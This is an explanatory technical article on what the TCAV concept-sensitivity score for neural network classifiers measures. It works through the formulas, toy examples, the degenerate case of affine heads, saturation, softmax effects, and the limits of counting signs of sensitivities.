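# What the TCAV Score Measures

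## How the TCAV score is computed

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) checks whether a trained neural network's prediction of a class responds to a concept that people can name. The usual example is whether an image classifier's prediction of "zebra" responds to stripes. The analyst supplies a few dozen pictures of striped things and finds the direction in the network's internal state that leads towards them. For each zebra picture, the analyst then determines whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it would, so a score of 0.9 means that the step would raise the output for nine zebra pictures in ten.

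Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). At the time, many tools for explaining image classifiers weighted each pixel of a single picture by its effect on the output. But concepts such as stripes or gender don't correspond to individual pixels, and a map of one picture doesn't show whether the same holds for the rest of the class. Kim and colleagues wanted a method that would give one number for a whole class and let users test any concept, including one absent from the training labels, without changing the network. They also wanted people with little or no knowledge of machine learning to be able to use the result. On their code page, they say the method makes sense to anyone who can understand the concept being tested. In a 2018 talk summarised by Domino Data Lab, Kim presented TCAV as a way to measure whether a model reflects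 expert knowledge or a bias.

If non-experts are to rely on the number for purposes like these, it matters a good deal what goes into it.

### From examples to a direction

A classifier network computes its answer in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, starting from the pixels (or words, or table entries) and ending with one number per class. To compute a TCAV score, the analyst picks one layer and splits the network there into two functions. The first, f, takes an input x to its activations f(x), the list of numbers computed at that layer. The second, the head, takes the activations to the logits, which are the raw outputs for the classes before the network converts them to probabilities. Each score concerns one class, so h denotes the head's logit for that class, and the logit for input x is h(f(x)). The analyst can split the network after any layer. As Aslam, Chattha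 and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-TCAV*, the split need not match the usual boundary between the part of a network that extracts features and the part that classifies.

Next the analyst collects a set of inputs that show the concept and a second set picked at random. The concept images need not contain zebras or come from the network's training data. They are usually scarce, whereas random examples take almost no effort to collect. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, give 50 as the average number of examples per concept in Broden, a widely used collection of annotated images. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals and matched positive controls*, applied TCAV to networks that detect skin cancer, using 100 images per concept where another network had supplied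 the concept labels and 60 where human experts had.

The analyst runs both sets through f, keeps the activations, and fits a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier computes a weighted sum w·a + b of the activations a, where the dot product w·a is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It labels an example "concept" when the sum is positive and "random" when it is negative. The points where the sum is zero form a flat boundary. If a and a′ both lie on that boundary, then w·(a − a′) = 0, so w is at right angles to the boundary. It points toward the concept's side because the sum increases in that direction. The vector w is the concept activation vector, or CAV, written v from here on. Some analysts, including Rahman and colleagues, rescale it to length 1.

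TCAV can use different kinds of linear classifier. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original code defaults to a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets. They mainly analyze logistic regression, which fits a probability that an example belongs to the concept set. A simpler method, the difference of means, subtracts the average of the random activations from the average of the concept activations, with no fitting. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of 46 times for this method. Each method gives a direction from the random examples towards the concept examples, but these directions generally differ.

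Analysts usually hold back some of the examples (a quarter, in Rahman and colleagues' case) to check that the classifier can sort examples it has not seen. If it can, the network encodes the concept at that layer, in the sense that a simple classifier can detect the concept from the activations. If it cannot, there is little reason to think that v is related to the concept. A software bug can also make the reported accuracy wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that version 0.9.0 of Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, reported an accuracy of 0.5 on a toy example with two perfectly separable sets, because of a mistake in how the code read the classifier's output. The bug did not affect the CAVs themselves.

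### From the direction to a score

The second half of the procedure concerns the inputs of the class. For each one, the analyst computes the gradient of the logit at f(x), written ∇h(f(x)). This is a list with one number per activation, and each number is the rate at which the logit changes when that activation alone increases. The dot product of the gradient with the CAV is the concept sensitivity:

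S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

S(x) equals the directional derivative of the logit along v. This is the change in the logit when the activations move from f(x) to f(x) + εv, divided by ε, in the limit as ε goes to zero. A small enough step towards the concept raises the logit if S(x) is positive and lowers it if S(x) is negative. The step changes the activations but not the pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method replaces only the second part of the network with a linear approximation, and computes a new one at every input.

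The TCAV score is then the share of the class's inputs with a positive concept sensitivity:

score = |{x in class : S(x) > 0}| / |class|

The vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) write the same quantity as an average over inputs. Each input contributes 1 if its sensitivity is positive and 0 if it is zero or negative, regardless of the sensitivity's size.

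"The class" here means the inputs that carry the label, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. The score can also be computed on other inputs. Rahman and colleagues computed the sensitivity of the melanoma logit on 166 images of melanomas and again on 166 images of benign lesions, which gives two scores for the same class and concept.

Raising a class's logit does not always raise its probability, a small point that informal descriptions tend to overlook. The probability of "zebra" depends on all the logits, so a step that raises the zebra logit may raise the horse logit by more and leave "zebra" less probable. Aslam and colleagues describe the score as the fraction of inputs for which the model's "prediction confidence" increases, but their formula, like everyone else's, uses the class's own logit.

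For image networks, the analyst must also choose how to handle position, because at most layers the activations form a grid, with the same features computed at each position in the picture. Captum flattens the grid into a list, so the CAV has a separate weight for each feature at each position. Rahman and colleagues instead averaged the activations over all positions before fitting the CAV, and summed the gradient over the same positions. This version measures the effect of moving the activations along v everywhere in the picture at once. They ran both versions on the same networks, and the results agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.41. The two set-ups also differed in other respects, so the treatment of the grid may account for only part of the disagreement. Still, two TCAV scores reported for the same layer may measure rather different things.

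Computing the score for a single audit takes a modest amount of computation. Aslam and colleagues count one fit of the linear classifier, plus one forward pass and one backward pass for each class input, with the backward pass stopping at the chosen layer. The computation becomes a burden mainly when someone recomputes the score many times, for instance to steer a network while it trains.

Each run draws a new set of random examples, so the CAV differs slightly between runs and the score often does too. Analysts therefore usually train several CAVs, each with its own random examples, average their scores to get the multi-run TCAV score, and test whether the individual scores differ from what chance would produce.

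### The calculation by hand

Suppose that the chosen layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂. The concept examples have average activations (1.6, 1.8) and the random examples have average activations (1.0, 1.0). The difference of means gives the CAV v = (0.6, 0.8), which happens to have length 1. Let the logit for the class be

h(a₁, a₂) = 3a₁ − a₂²

The logit changes at the constant rate 3 in a₁ and at the rate −2a₂ in a₂, so the gradient is (3, −2a₂). Its dot product with the CAV is

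S = 3 × 0.6 − 2a₂ × 0.8 = 1.8 − 1.6a₂

The first activation has dropped out, since the logit rises with a₁ at the same rate everywhere. The second has stayed in, and it is what makes the sensitivity differ from input to input. Take five inputs from the class:

| a₂ | Gradient | S | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | 1.8 | yes |
| 0.5 | (3, −1) | 1.0 | yes |
| 1 | (3, −2) | 0.2 | yes |
| 1.25 | (3, −2.5) | −0.2 | no |
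| 2 | (3, −4) | −1.4 | no |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5 = 0.6.

We can confirm the third row by taking a step of 0.01 along the CAV from a₂ = 1. The first activation grows by 0.006, which adds 0.018 to the logit. The second grows from 1 to 1.008, so its square grows from 1 to 1.016064, which subtracts 0.016064 from the logit. The logit therefore rises by 0.001936, or about 0.194 per unit of step, close to the derivative of 0.2. A smaller step would bring the two values closer.

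The sensitivity S changes sign at a₂ = 1.125. The inputs at 1 and 1.25 are close together but have sensitivities of opposite sign, so only one of them counts toward the score. The inputs at 1.25 and 2 have sensitivities of the same sign, so they affect the score equally, even though the sensitivity at 2 is seven times as large. Doubling the length of the CAV would double every S and leave the score at 0.6. Kim and colleagues noted in 2018 that the score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity, and that one could use a different measure that takes the magnitudes into account. Captum offers one such measure alongside the ordinary count. It divides the sum of the positive sensitivities by the sum of the absolute values of all the sensitivities, which for the five inputs gives 3.0/4.6, or about 0.65.

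### One concept against another

To compare stripes with dots, an analyst can fit the classifier to striped pictures and dotted pictures instead of using random examples as the second set. The resulting vector is a relative CAV. Kim and colleagues proposed it for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs tend to point in similar directions. If the CAVs are computed as differences of means, and both concepts use the same set of random examples, the relative CAV equals the CAV for stripes minus the CAV for dots. The relative sensitivity is therefore the sensitivity to stripes minus the sensitivity to dots. A positive value means that a step towards stripes increases the logit more, or decreases it less, than a step towards dots. It does not show whether either step increases the logit.

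Swapping the two concepts reverses the vector, which flips the sign of every sensitivity. The scores for "stripes against dots" and "dots against stripes" therefore add up to 1, unless some sensitivity is exactly zero. Captum's documentation shows such pairs in its sample output, for instance 0.58 and 0.42. Captum treats random pictures as another concept, so an ordinary CAV in that library is one where the other concept is "random".

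### Reading the number

According to Wenkmann and Garreau, a score close to 1 is usually taken to mean that the concept shifts the classification towards the class, a low score that it works against the class, and a score near 0.5 that it has no consistent effect. Kim and colleagues also took high scores as a sign that a concept matters for a class, and they counted a concept as related to the class only if the scores from repeated runs differed significantly from 0.5.

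The value 0.5 was chosen because of the same symmetry that governs relative CAVs. If both sets of examples are random, the choice of which to treat as the concept is arbitrary, and swapping them turns a score of T into 1 − T. The average over many such draws must therefore be 0.5, again leaving exact zeros aside, though a single meaningless direction need not score near 0.5.

Low scores are harder to interpret. A score of 0 means that no input had a positive sensitivity, which normally means that a step towards the concept would lower the logit for every input, a consistent negative effect. Yet when Kim and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, they presented a low score as the expected result for a concept that is irrelevant to the grade. A concept that doctors ignore may lower the logit, but a score near 0 is poor evidence that the concept has no effect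 on the network's output.

The TCAV score depends on the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes, so five sensitivities of −0.001 give the same score as five of −100. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a low score as "a strong negative effect", but the formula supports "frequent" rather than "strong". Schnoor and colleagues describe scores near 1 as predominantly positive influence and scores near 0 as predominantly negative influence, which is closer to what the score measures.

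The definition has not changed since 2018. In 2026, Aslam and colleagues use the same two formulas, and Rahman and colleagues define the score as the share of target images with a positive directional derivative. Schnoor and colleagues want to replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one, in which a sensitivity near zero counts as roughly half, but they also start from the 2018 formula and call it the standard TCAV score.

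## What a derivative at one point says about a nonlinear network

The concept sensitivity S(x) depends on the head only through its gradient at the point f(x), so two heads with the same gradient there give the same sensitivity even if they behave differently elsewhere. If a head computes a weighted sum, its gradient is the same everywhere and determines the effect of a step of any length. Most heads also contain nonlinear operations, such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For these heads, the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of adding or removing a concept.

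Most of the examples below use a layer with a single activation, a, that measures the concept directly. The CAV is then v = 1, and S is the ordinary derivative of the logit h(a).

### When the head is affine

Aslam and colleagues proved in 2026 that TCAV degenerates when the head is affine, that is, a weighted sum plus a constant. Write the logit for the class as

h(a) = w·a + b

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The theorem states that S(x) is then the same for every input, and that the TCAV score is 1 if w·v is positive and 0 otherwise.

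Raising one activation by a small amount changes the logit by that amount times the activation's weight, so the gradient equals w at every point. Therefore S(x) = w·v, which does not depend on x. This means S(x) is positive for all of the class's inputs or for none of them, so the fraction of inputs with S(x) > 0 is either 1 or 0.

The CAV (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier worked example can serve as a check. With the logit 2a₁ − a₂, w·v is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the score is 1. With the logit a₁ − a₂, w·v is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the score is 0. Neither calculation uses any inputs from the class.

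Affine heads are common. Image networks such as ResNet, Inception and DenseNet end by averaging each feature over all positions, after which one fully connected layer turns the averages into logits. As Aslam and colleagues point out, everything after the average-pooling layer is therefore affine. (Some networks put dropout there, but it randomly switches off activations only during training.) The language model RoBERTa is an exception. Its standard classification head contains a nonlinear operation, so Aslam and colleagues had to apply the theorem at a point inside that head, after the nonlinearity. Before the theorem, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues had already remarked in *Concept Gradient* (2022) that the sensitivity at the last hidden layer is constant, and they left that layer out of a comparison for this reason.

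The theorem also applies to the last convolutional block of Inception-v3 or ResNet-50, because average pooling is a weighted sum and the head after that block is therefore affine too. The scores that Aslam and colleagues report for those blocks fit this. They tested a necktie concept on a classifier of hair colour, using 30 CAVs per layer. With CAVs from support vector machines, the last block of Inception-v3 had a mean score of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507, which sixteen scores of 1 and fourteen scores of 0 would produce. The last block of ResNet-50 had a mean of 0.967 and a standard deviation of 0.183, which matches twenty-nine ones and one zero. DenseNet-121 has a ReLU between its last dense layer and the average pooling, so the head after that layer is not affine. The scores there had a mean of 0.452 and a standard deviation of 0.340, whereas zeros and ones with the same mean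 would have a standard deviation of about 0.51.

The necktie direction raises the logit for all of the photographs with some CAVs and for none of them with others, so the figure of 0.533 does not mean that it raises the logit for about half of them. The variation comes entirely from differences between the CAVs, which depend on the pictures sampled to train them and on how the classifier's fitting converges.

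When the CAV is a difference of means, the constant w·v equals the average logit of the concept examples minus the average logit of the random examples, because b cancels in the subtraction. In the toy case, the logit 2a₁ − a₂ is 1.4 at the concept average (1.6, 1.8) and 1.0 at the random average (1.0, 1.0), and the difference is the 0.4 found above. At such a layer, a score of 1 for stripes and zebra means that striped pictures have a higher zebra logit, on average, than random pictures. An analyst could find that out by running the two sets of pictures through the network, without computing gradients or using any zebra pictures. It may be worth knowing, but it is a fact about how the network responds to the concept pictures. The zebra pictures can affect the score only at earlier layers.

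### What variation across inputs means

If the head is nonlinear, S(x) can differ between inputs, and a single CAV can give a score such as 0.7. That score means the slope along the CAV is positive at 70% of the class's inputs and zero or negative at the rest. Readers can easily mistake it for a moderately strong effect.

A network made of ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, so the space of activations divides into regions, and the head is affine within each one. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the gradient of such a function is constant within a region. The sensitivity changes only at a boundary, where some ReLU switches on or off. So the TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs whose activations lie in regions where the slope along the CAV is positive.

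Suppose that one activation, s, measures how striped a picture is, on a scale from just above 0 to 1. Another activation, m, is 1 if a horse-shaped body is visible and 0 if it is not. Let the zebra logit be

h(s, m) = ReLU(s + 2m − 2) − 0.5s

and let the CAV point along s. When the body is visible, the ReLU receives s and passes it through, so the logit is 0.5s and the sensitivity is +0.5. When the body is hidden, the ReLU receives s − 2, which is negative, and outputs 0. The logit is then −0.5s and the sensitivity −0.5. If 70 of 100 zebra pictures show the body, the score is 0.7.

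In this network, the score of 0.7 is the proportion of test pictures that show the body. The effect has size 0.5 in every picture, and only its direction varies. If the analyst used a test set where 40 in 100 pictures show the body, the same network and CAV would give a score of 0.4. An intermediate score is thus a sign of interaction, meaning that the effect of a little more of the concept depends on what else the input contains or how much of the concept it already has.

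This complicates comparisons between layers. A score of 1 at the average-pooling layer and 0.7 a few layers earlier would not show that the concept matters more towards the end of the network, because a single CAV cannot produce a score of 0.7 at the later layer. How closely scores agree across the layers of real networks is an empirical question.

### Small steps and large ones

The derivative gives the effect of a step as its length shrinks to zero. Over longer steps, curvature can reverse the effect. Take the logit h(a) = a − a² and an input at a = 0.4. The derivative is 1 − 2a = +0.2, so the input counts towards the score. The logit there is 0.24, and it changes as follows when the activation increases:

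| Step | New logit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2419 | +0.0019 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | +0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.56 | −0.8 |

The largest gain available is 0.01, at a step of 0.1. A step of 1 costs eighty times as much.

The change in the logit is guaranteed to have the same sign as S for any step shorter than 2|S|/M, where M is the fastest rate at which the slope changes along the step. This is because the change after a step of length t differs from the straight-line prediction tS by at most Mt²/2. In the example, M is 2 and S is 0.2, so the limit is 0.2, which is exactly where the gain in the table vanishes. For a ReLU head, the straight-line prediction is exact up to the first boundary between regions and can fail anywhere beyond it. The TCAV score contains no information about either limit.

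The result therefore depends on how large a step people mean by adding stripes to a picture. A natural choice is the distance from the average random example to the average concept example, which is 1 in the earlier worked example with the logit 3a₁ − a₂². A full step adds 1.8 to the logit through the first activation and subtracts 1.6a₂ + 0.64 through the second, for a net change of 1.16 − 1.6a₂. For the five inputs at a₂ = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.25 and 2, the logit changes by 1.16, 0.36, −0.44, −0.84 and −2.04. It rises for only two inputs, while the derivative was positive for three, so the score would be 0.4 with full steps instead of 0.6 with infinitesimal ones.

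A concept can contribute positively to a logit and still have a negative sensitivity. For h(a) = a − a² at a = 0.6, the derivative is −0.2, so the input does not count toward the TCAV score. Yet removing the concept by moving a to 0 lowers the logit from 0.24 to 0. The derivative is negative because the logit peaks at a = 0.5, and the input is already past that point.

Kim and colleagues describe TCAV as a kind of perturbation method, on the grounds that it moves data points towards a concept that people can relate to. This description suggests a visible change, but their formula takes the limit as the size of the move goes to zero. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replaced the derivative with a finite step after concluding that the first-order approximation failed even for a 3% change in image contrast. Someone must choose the length of a finite step,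 though, and a long one may lead to activations that no real picture would produce.

### Saturation

The best-known problem with gradients is saturation, where the output has levelled off. The term refers to two different things, which affect the TCAV score very differently.

A smooth squashing function can shrink a derivative without changing its sign. The logistic function turns a single logit into a probability p, and its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0099 when p = 0.99. A concept with the same effect on the logit in both cases has about 25 times less effect on the probability in the second. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the probability is p(1 − p) times the sensitivity of the logit. This slope is always positive, so the two sensitivities have the same sign. The TCAV score depends only on signs, so it is the same for either output, and for any other function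 of the logit whose slope is positive everywhere.

Measures that use magnitudes can change between logits and probabilities even when the TCAV score does not. Suppose that three inputs have p = 0.99 and a logit sensitivity of +1, and a fourth has p = 0.5 and a logit sensitivity of −1. The TCAV score is 0.75 on both logits and probabilities. Captum's magnitude measure, the positive share of the total absolute sensitivity, is also 0.75 on logits. On probabilities it falls to 0.0297/0.2797, or about 0.11, because each sensitivity is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for the three confident predictions and 0.25 for the fourth.

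Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) apply the point to concept sensitivity in *Best of both worlds*. A high directional derivative means that the gradient lines up with the CAV, but it does not measure how much the concept contributed to the decision. Moving further towards the concept might raise a prediction from 0.9 to 0.92, or from 0.1 to 0.9.

The count fails in the other kind of saturation, where the function is truly flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only this gradient assigns no importance to x, even though x alone determines the output.

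In TCAV, the same example has the logit h(a) = min(a, 1). Suppose every input in the class has a = 2, as might happen if all zebras had more than enough stripes to maximize the logit. Every sensitivity is then exactly 0, and so is the score, because it counts only sensitivities above 0. Yet removing the concept from any of these inputs, by setting a to 0, would lower the logit from 1 to 0. The score is also 0 for the logit h(a) = −a, where more of the concept always lowers the logit.

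A network could come to compute 1 − ReLU(1 − a) by using the ReLU to detect missing stripes and subtracting its output from the "zebra" score. In an ordinary zebra picture, the ReLU outputs zero, and it still outputs zero after a small step.

The gradual count that Schnoor and colleagues propose assigns 1/2 to an input whose gradient is zero, so the class above would score 0.5. This distinguishes it from a class whose output the concept lowers, but a concept with no influence anywhere would also get 0.5. Captum's magnitude measure is undefined here because it becomes 0 divided by 0.

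A trained network with thousands of activations will seldom have a sensitivity of exactly zero, but when the main effect has saturated, a negligible remainder determines its sign. If we add a small slope to the toy function, so that h(a) = min(a, 1) + 0.001a, the sensitivity at a = 2 is +0.001 and the score is 1. If the added term is −0.001a instead, the score is 0. Removing the concept lowers the output by almost the same amount in both cases, 1.002 in the first and 0.998 in the second.

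Measurements on image networks suggest that something like this does happen. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, faded 2,500 ImageNet photographs in from a uniform baseline and tracked the logit of the labelled class. On average, the logit had completed 90% of its rise by 28% of the way from baseline to photograph in Inception-v3, 38% in ResNet-50 and 49% in VGG-19, so the finished photograph tends to lie well inside the flat part that follows the rise. The gradient there was smaller than during the rise but still well above zero, and it pointed in a different direction. To compare directions, they summed the gradients over the rising part and over the flat part, weighting each by the change in the pixels. The cosine similarity between the two sums, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles,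 was 0.26 for Inception-v3, 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for VGG-19. When they deleted pixels in order of importance, rankings from the rising part also matched the effect on the output better than rankings from the flat part in all three networks.

These gradients were taken with respect to pixels and not projected onto a CAV, so they are only indirect evidence about TCAV. If heads behave the same way, the sign of S(x) at a confidently classified input comes from a gradient that has little in common with the one that built up the logit. Several later methods, including Schrouff and colleagues' and *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024), therefore add up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input instead of using only the gradient at the input.

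Saturation can also occur before the chosen layer, with the reverse effect. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) compares an Inception network's activations for 30 images with its activations for copies with scaled-down pixel values. At the deepest Inception layer, the cosine distance to the original activations was below 0.01 for every scale above 0.6, so the activations had nearly stopped responding. TCAV differentiates only the head, so it does not detect this saturation. For example, if f(x) = min(x, 1) and h(a) = a, then at x = 2 the sensitivity is +1 and the score is 1, although increasing x would change neither the activation nor the logit.

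### Logits and probabilities

With more than two classes, the network converts logits to probabilities through the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(hₖ) / (exp(h₁) + exp(h₂) + … + exp(hₙ))

A concept that adds 1 to every class's logit has no effect on any prediction, because every exponential in the softmax grows by the same factor, which cancels. For example, three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do three classes with logits 3, 2 and 1. But the concept's sensitivity is +1 for every class and every input, so its TCAV score is 1.0 for every class.

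*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on the attribution method DeepLIFT, makes this observation about a unit that feeds every logit with the same weight. It corrects for this by subtracting the average weight over all classes, so such a unit scores zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) does the same with contributions. Subtracting the average sensitivity over all classes would correct TCAV in the same way and remove the absurd result above.

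The correction does not always give the sign of the effect on the probability, however. Write Sₖ for the sensitivity of class k's logit. Differentiating the softmax gives the slope of the probability along the CAV:

slope of pₖ = pₖ × (Sₖ − S̄), where S̄ = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + … + pₙSₙ

A small step raises the probability of the class only if its own sensitivity exceeds S̄, an average in which each class counts in proportion to its current probability. Suppose that the sensitivities are 1 for zebra, 2 for horse and −3 for fish. Their plain average is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing. Now take two pictures with different probabilities:

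| Picture | p(zebra) | p(horse) | p(fish) | S̄ | Slope of zebra logit | Slope of zebra probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.41 | 1 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | −0.94 | 1 | +0.95 |

In picture A, the main alternative to zebra is horse, and the step raises the horse logit more than the zebra logit, so the probability of zebra falls. In picture B, the main alternative is fish, whose logit the step lowers, so the probability of zebra rises. Both pictures count towards the TCAV score because the zebra logit rises in both. This can happen even if the head is affine, with the same three sensitivities for every input. The theorem then fixes the score on logits at 1, although the probability rises in only half of the pictures. The theorem therefore holds for logits but fails once the softmax is part of the head.

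The usual argument for working with logits is that saturation distorts probabilities. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* recommends using the layer before the final squashing function because, once the output has saturated, a stronger contribution to the logit does not always produce a higher importance score. That argument is weaker for TCAV, since squashing shrinks a slope without reversing it. In picture A, competition between classes reverses the sign. The choice between logit and probability depends on whether the analyst wants to know what adds to the evidence for zebra or what makes the answer "zebra" more likely.

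The software documentation from the research programme DEEL defines the sensitivity on the logit but describes a positive value as a rise in the class's probability. Programs can use either the logit or the probability. For example, a program that differentiates the training loss −log pₖ and counts the inputs where a small step lowers it computes the share of inputs for which the class's probability rises. Anyone comparing scores from two programs needs to check which output each one differentiates.

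### A straight concept and a straight head

All of these difficulties concern the head. They would remain even if the CAV captured the concept perfectly, as it did in most of the toy functions, where the activation was the concept. TCAV also assumes that more of the concept always moves the activation in the same direction. Pfau and colleagues describe TCAV as making two linear approximations, one for how the earlier layers encode the concept and one for the layers that follow. Their finite step removes only the second approximation.

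Either assumption can fail without the other. For a concept that is not a straight direction, let the concept's strength be a², so that it is equally present at a = −1 and a = +1 and absent at a = 0. If the logit equals this strength, h(a) = a², then more of the concept always raises the logit, at a constant rate. Suppose the analyst collects three concept examples at +1, one at −1, and four random examples at 0. The difference of means is 0.5, so the CAV points to the right. The sensitivity is positive at a = +1 but negative at a = −1, because a step to the right from there moves towards 0 and weakens the concept. If half of the class's inputs lie on each side, the score is 0.5, which people usually read as no consistent effect.

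Checking the classifier's accuracy would not necessarily reveal the problem, since a boundary halfway between 0 and 1 sorts seven of these eight examples correctly. Even perfect accuracy would support only the assumption about the concept, because accuracy does not depend on the shape of the head. Kim and colleagues support their approach by citing research under the name "local linearity" for its finding that simple linear classifiers can recover meaningful directions from activations. That finding also supports only the assumption about the concept, because it does not establish that the logit changes linearly along those directions.

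Bai and colleagues drop the assumption that a concept is a straight direction. They train a second, nonlinear network to predict the concept, take the gradients of both networks at the same input, and combine them to estimate how fast the logit changes per unit of the concept. For a single concept, the estimate is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the squared length of the concept's gradient. In the example above, both gradients are 2a, so the estimate is 4a²/4a² = 1 on either side, which is correct. When the concept is a straight direction, the estimate has the same sign as the ordinary concept sensitivity.

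They tested the idea on a toy problem with two inputs between −1.65 and 1.65. The concepts were sin(0.5388x₀) and sin(0.9198x₁), and the target was 0.3633 times the first plus 0.2271 times the second. The target therefore changes at a constant rate with each concept, while each concept is a curved function of its input. After training a network on the target, they compared the estimated rates with the true ones. The mean squared error was between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs at three hidden layers, and 0.0036 for the nonlinear method. The comparison somewhat disadvantages CAVs, because rescaling a CAV to length 1 discards the concept's units, which may account for part of the error. Both sine curves also rise over the whole range of inputs, so a straight direction along each input axis would get every sign right. The experiment shows errors in the size of the estimated rates, which TCAV's count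 does not use.

The two assumptions favor different layers. Bai and colleagues found that in three image networks trained on bird species, linear classifiers generally predicted attributes such as bill shape more accurately at later layers, and most accurately at the final one. But the head is affine at that layer, so a single CAV can only give a score of 0 or 1.

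## What is lost when only signs are counted

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of the concept sensitivity S(x), even when S(x) is a good guide to the concept's effect at every input and curvature and saturation cause no problems.

### Two concepts compared

Take a class of 100 inputs and two concepts:

| Concept | Sensitivities | TCAV score | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.01 on all 100 inputs | 1.0 | 0.01 |
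| B | +5 on 60 inputs, −0.01 on 40 | 0.6 | 2.996 |

The mean for B is (60 × 5 − 40 × 0.01)/100 = 2.996, about 300 times the mean for A, but A ranks well ahead by TCAV score. B's score of 0.6 would usually be taken to suggest that the concept has little consistent effect.

If B's 40 tiny sensitivities changed from −0.01 to +0.01, its score would rise from 0.6 to 1.0, while its mean would rise only from 2.996 to 3.004. If instead its 60 large sensitivities shrank from 5 to 0.001, its score would stay at 0.6.

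The score therefore measures how common a positive response is among the class's inputs. Schnoor and colleagues aptly call this the "prevalence" of positive derivatives. Kim and colleagues called the score a measure of the "relative importance" of each concept to each class, which encourages readers to rank concepts by it. Such a ranking is sound if "important" means that a small step would often raise the logit, but it does not rank concepts by the size of their effect.

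Something similar happens in real networks. Schrouff and colleagues tested six concepts on the "basketball" class of an EfficientNet-B3 image classifier. The ball, hoop, floor and jersey tied with a TCAV score of 1, while perceived race scored 0.91 and perceived gender 0.85. They also averaged integrated conceptual sensitivity, which adds up gradients along a path and retains their size. On this measure, the ball ranked first, followed by the hoop and then the floor and jersey, while race and gender were indistinguishable from directions trained on shuffled labels. The path may account for part of the difference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of discarding magnitudes.

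### What scores of 0.5 and 0 can mean

Very different sets of sensitivities give a score of 0.5:

| Sensitivities | Score | Mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 on 50 inputs, −5 on 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| +0.001 on 50, −0.001 on 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 |
| +5 on 50, −0.001 on 50 | 0.5 | 2.4995 | 2.5005 |
| +0.001 on 50, −5 on 50 | 0.5 | −2.4995 | 2.5005 |

In the first row, the concept strongly raises or lowers the logit for every input, depending on what else the input contains. The second row looks like noise around zero. In the third, the concept strongly raises the logit for half of the class and has almost no effect on the rest.

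The common reading of 0.5 as "no consistent effect" suits the first two rows but is misleading for the other two, where every sizable effect has the same sign. Reading 0.5 as "no effect" suits only the second row, yet some researchers have built this reading into their measures. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) treats 0.5 as the score for no sensitivity and reports the distance from it, |score − 0.5|. Pfau and colleagues measure the effect of a finite step on each image, but they too count signs over the class, and they subtract 0.5 so that 0 stands for an irrelevant concept. Under both conventions, the network would appear not to respond to the concept in the first row.

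At layers with an affine head, a single CAV always scores 0 or 1, so the distance from 0.5 is always the largest possible, even if the CAV is a random direction.

A score of 0 is just as ambiguous, since the sensitivities can be strongly negative, barely negative, or zero because the gradients are zero. Reversing the CAV identifies the last case, because the score becomes 1 if all the sensitivities were negative and stays at 0 if they were all zero. In general, the original and reversed scores add up to 1 minus the share of inputs with zero sensitivity. No similar check distinguishes strongly negative sensitivities from barely negative ones.

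Schrouff and colleagues found a score of 0.0002 for a "zigzagged" concept and the zebra class, which suggests that the concept counted against the class in almost every image. Yet its integrated sensitivities overlapped with those of directions trained on shuffled labels, so the effect may have been consistently negative but negligible in size.

Whether an effect of exactly zero counts as positive is a convention. Pfau and colleagues count it as positive, so a concept that changes nothing anywhere would get +0.5, the highest value on their scale. The TCAV formula would give the same concept the lowest possible score.

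### The case for counting signs

Schrouff and colleagues say that TCAV counts signs because the scale of the derivatives is unknown in advance. In a network with ReLUs, for example, we can multiply all the weights and constants that produce a layer's activations by 10, and divide the weights that the next layer applies to them by 10, without changing the network's outputs. The activations become ten times as large and the gradient a tenth as large. With a CAV of length 1, every sensitivity also falls to a tenth, but the signs stay the same, and so does the TCAV score. Mean sensitivities of 3 at one layer and 0.3 at another may therefore differ only because the layers' activations are in different units.

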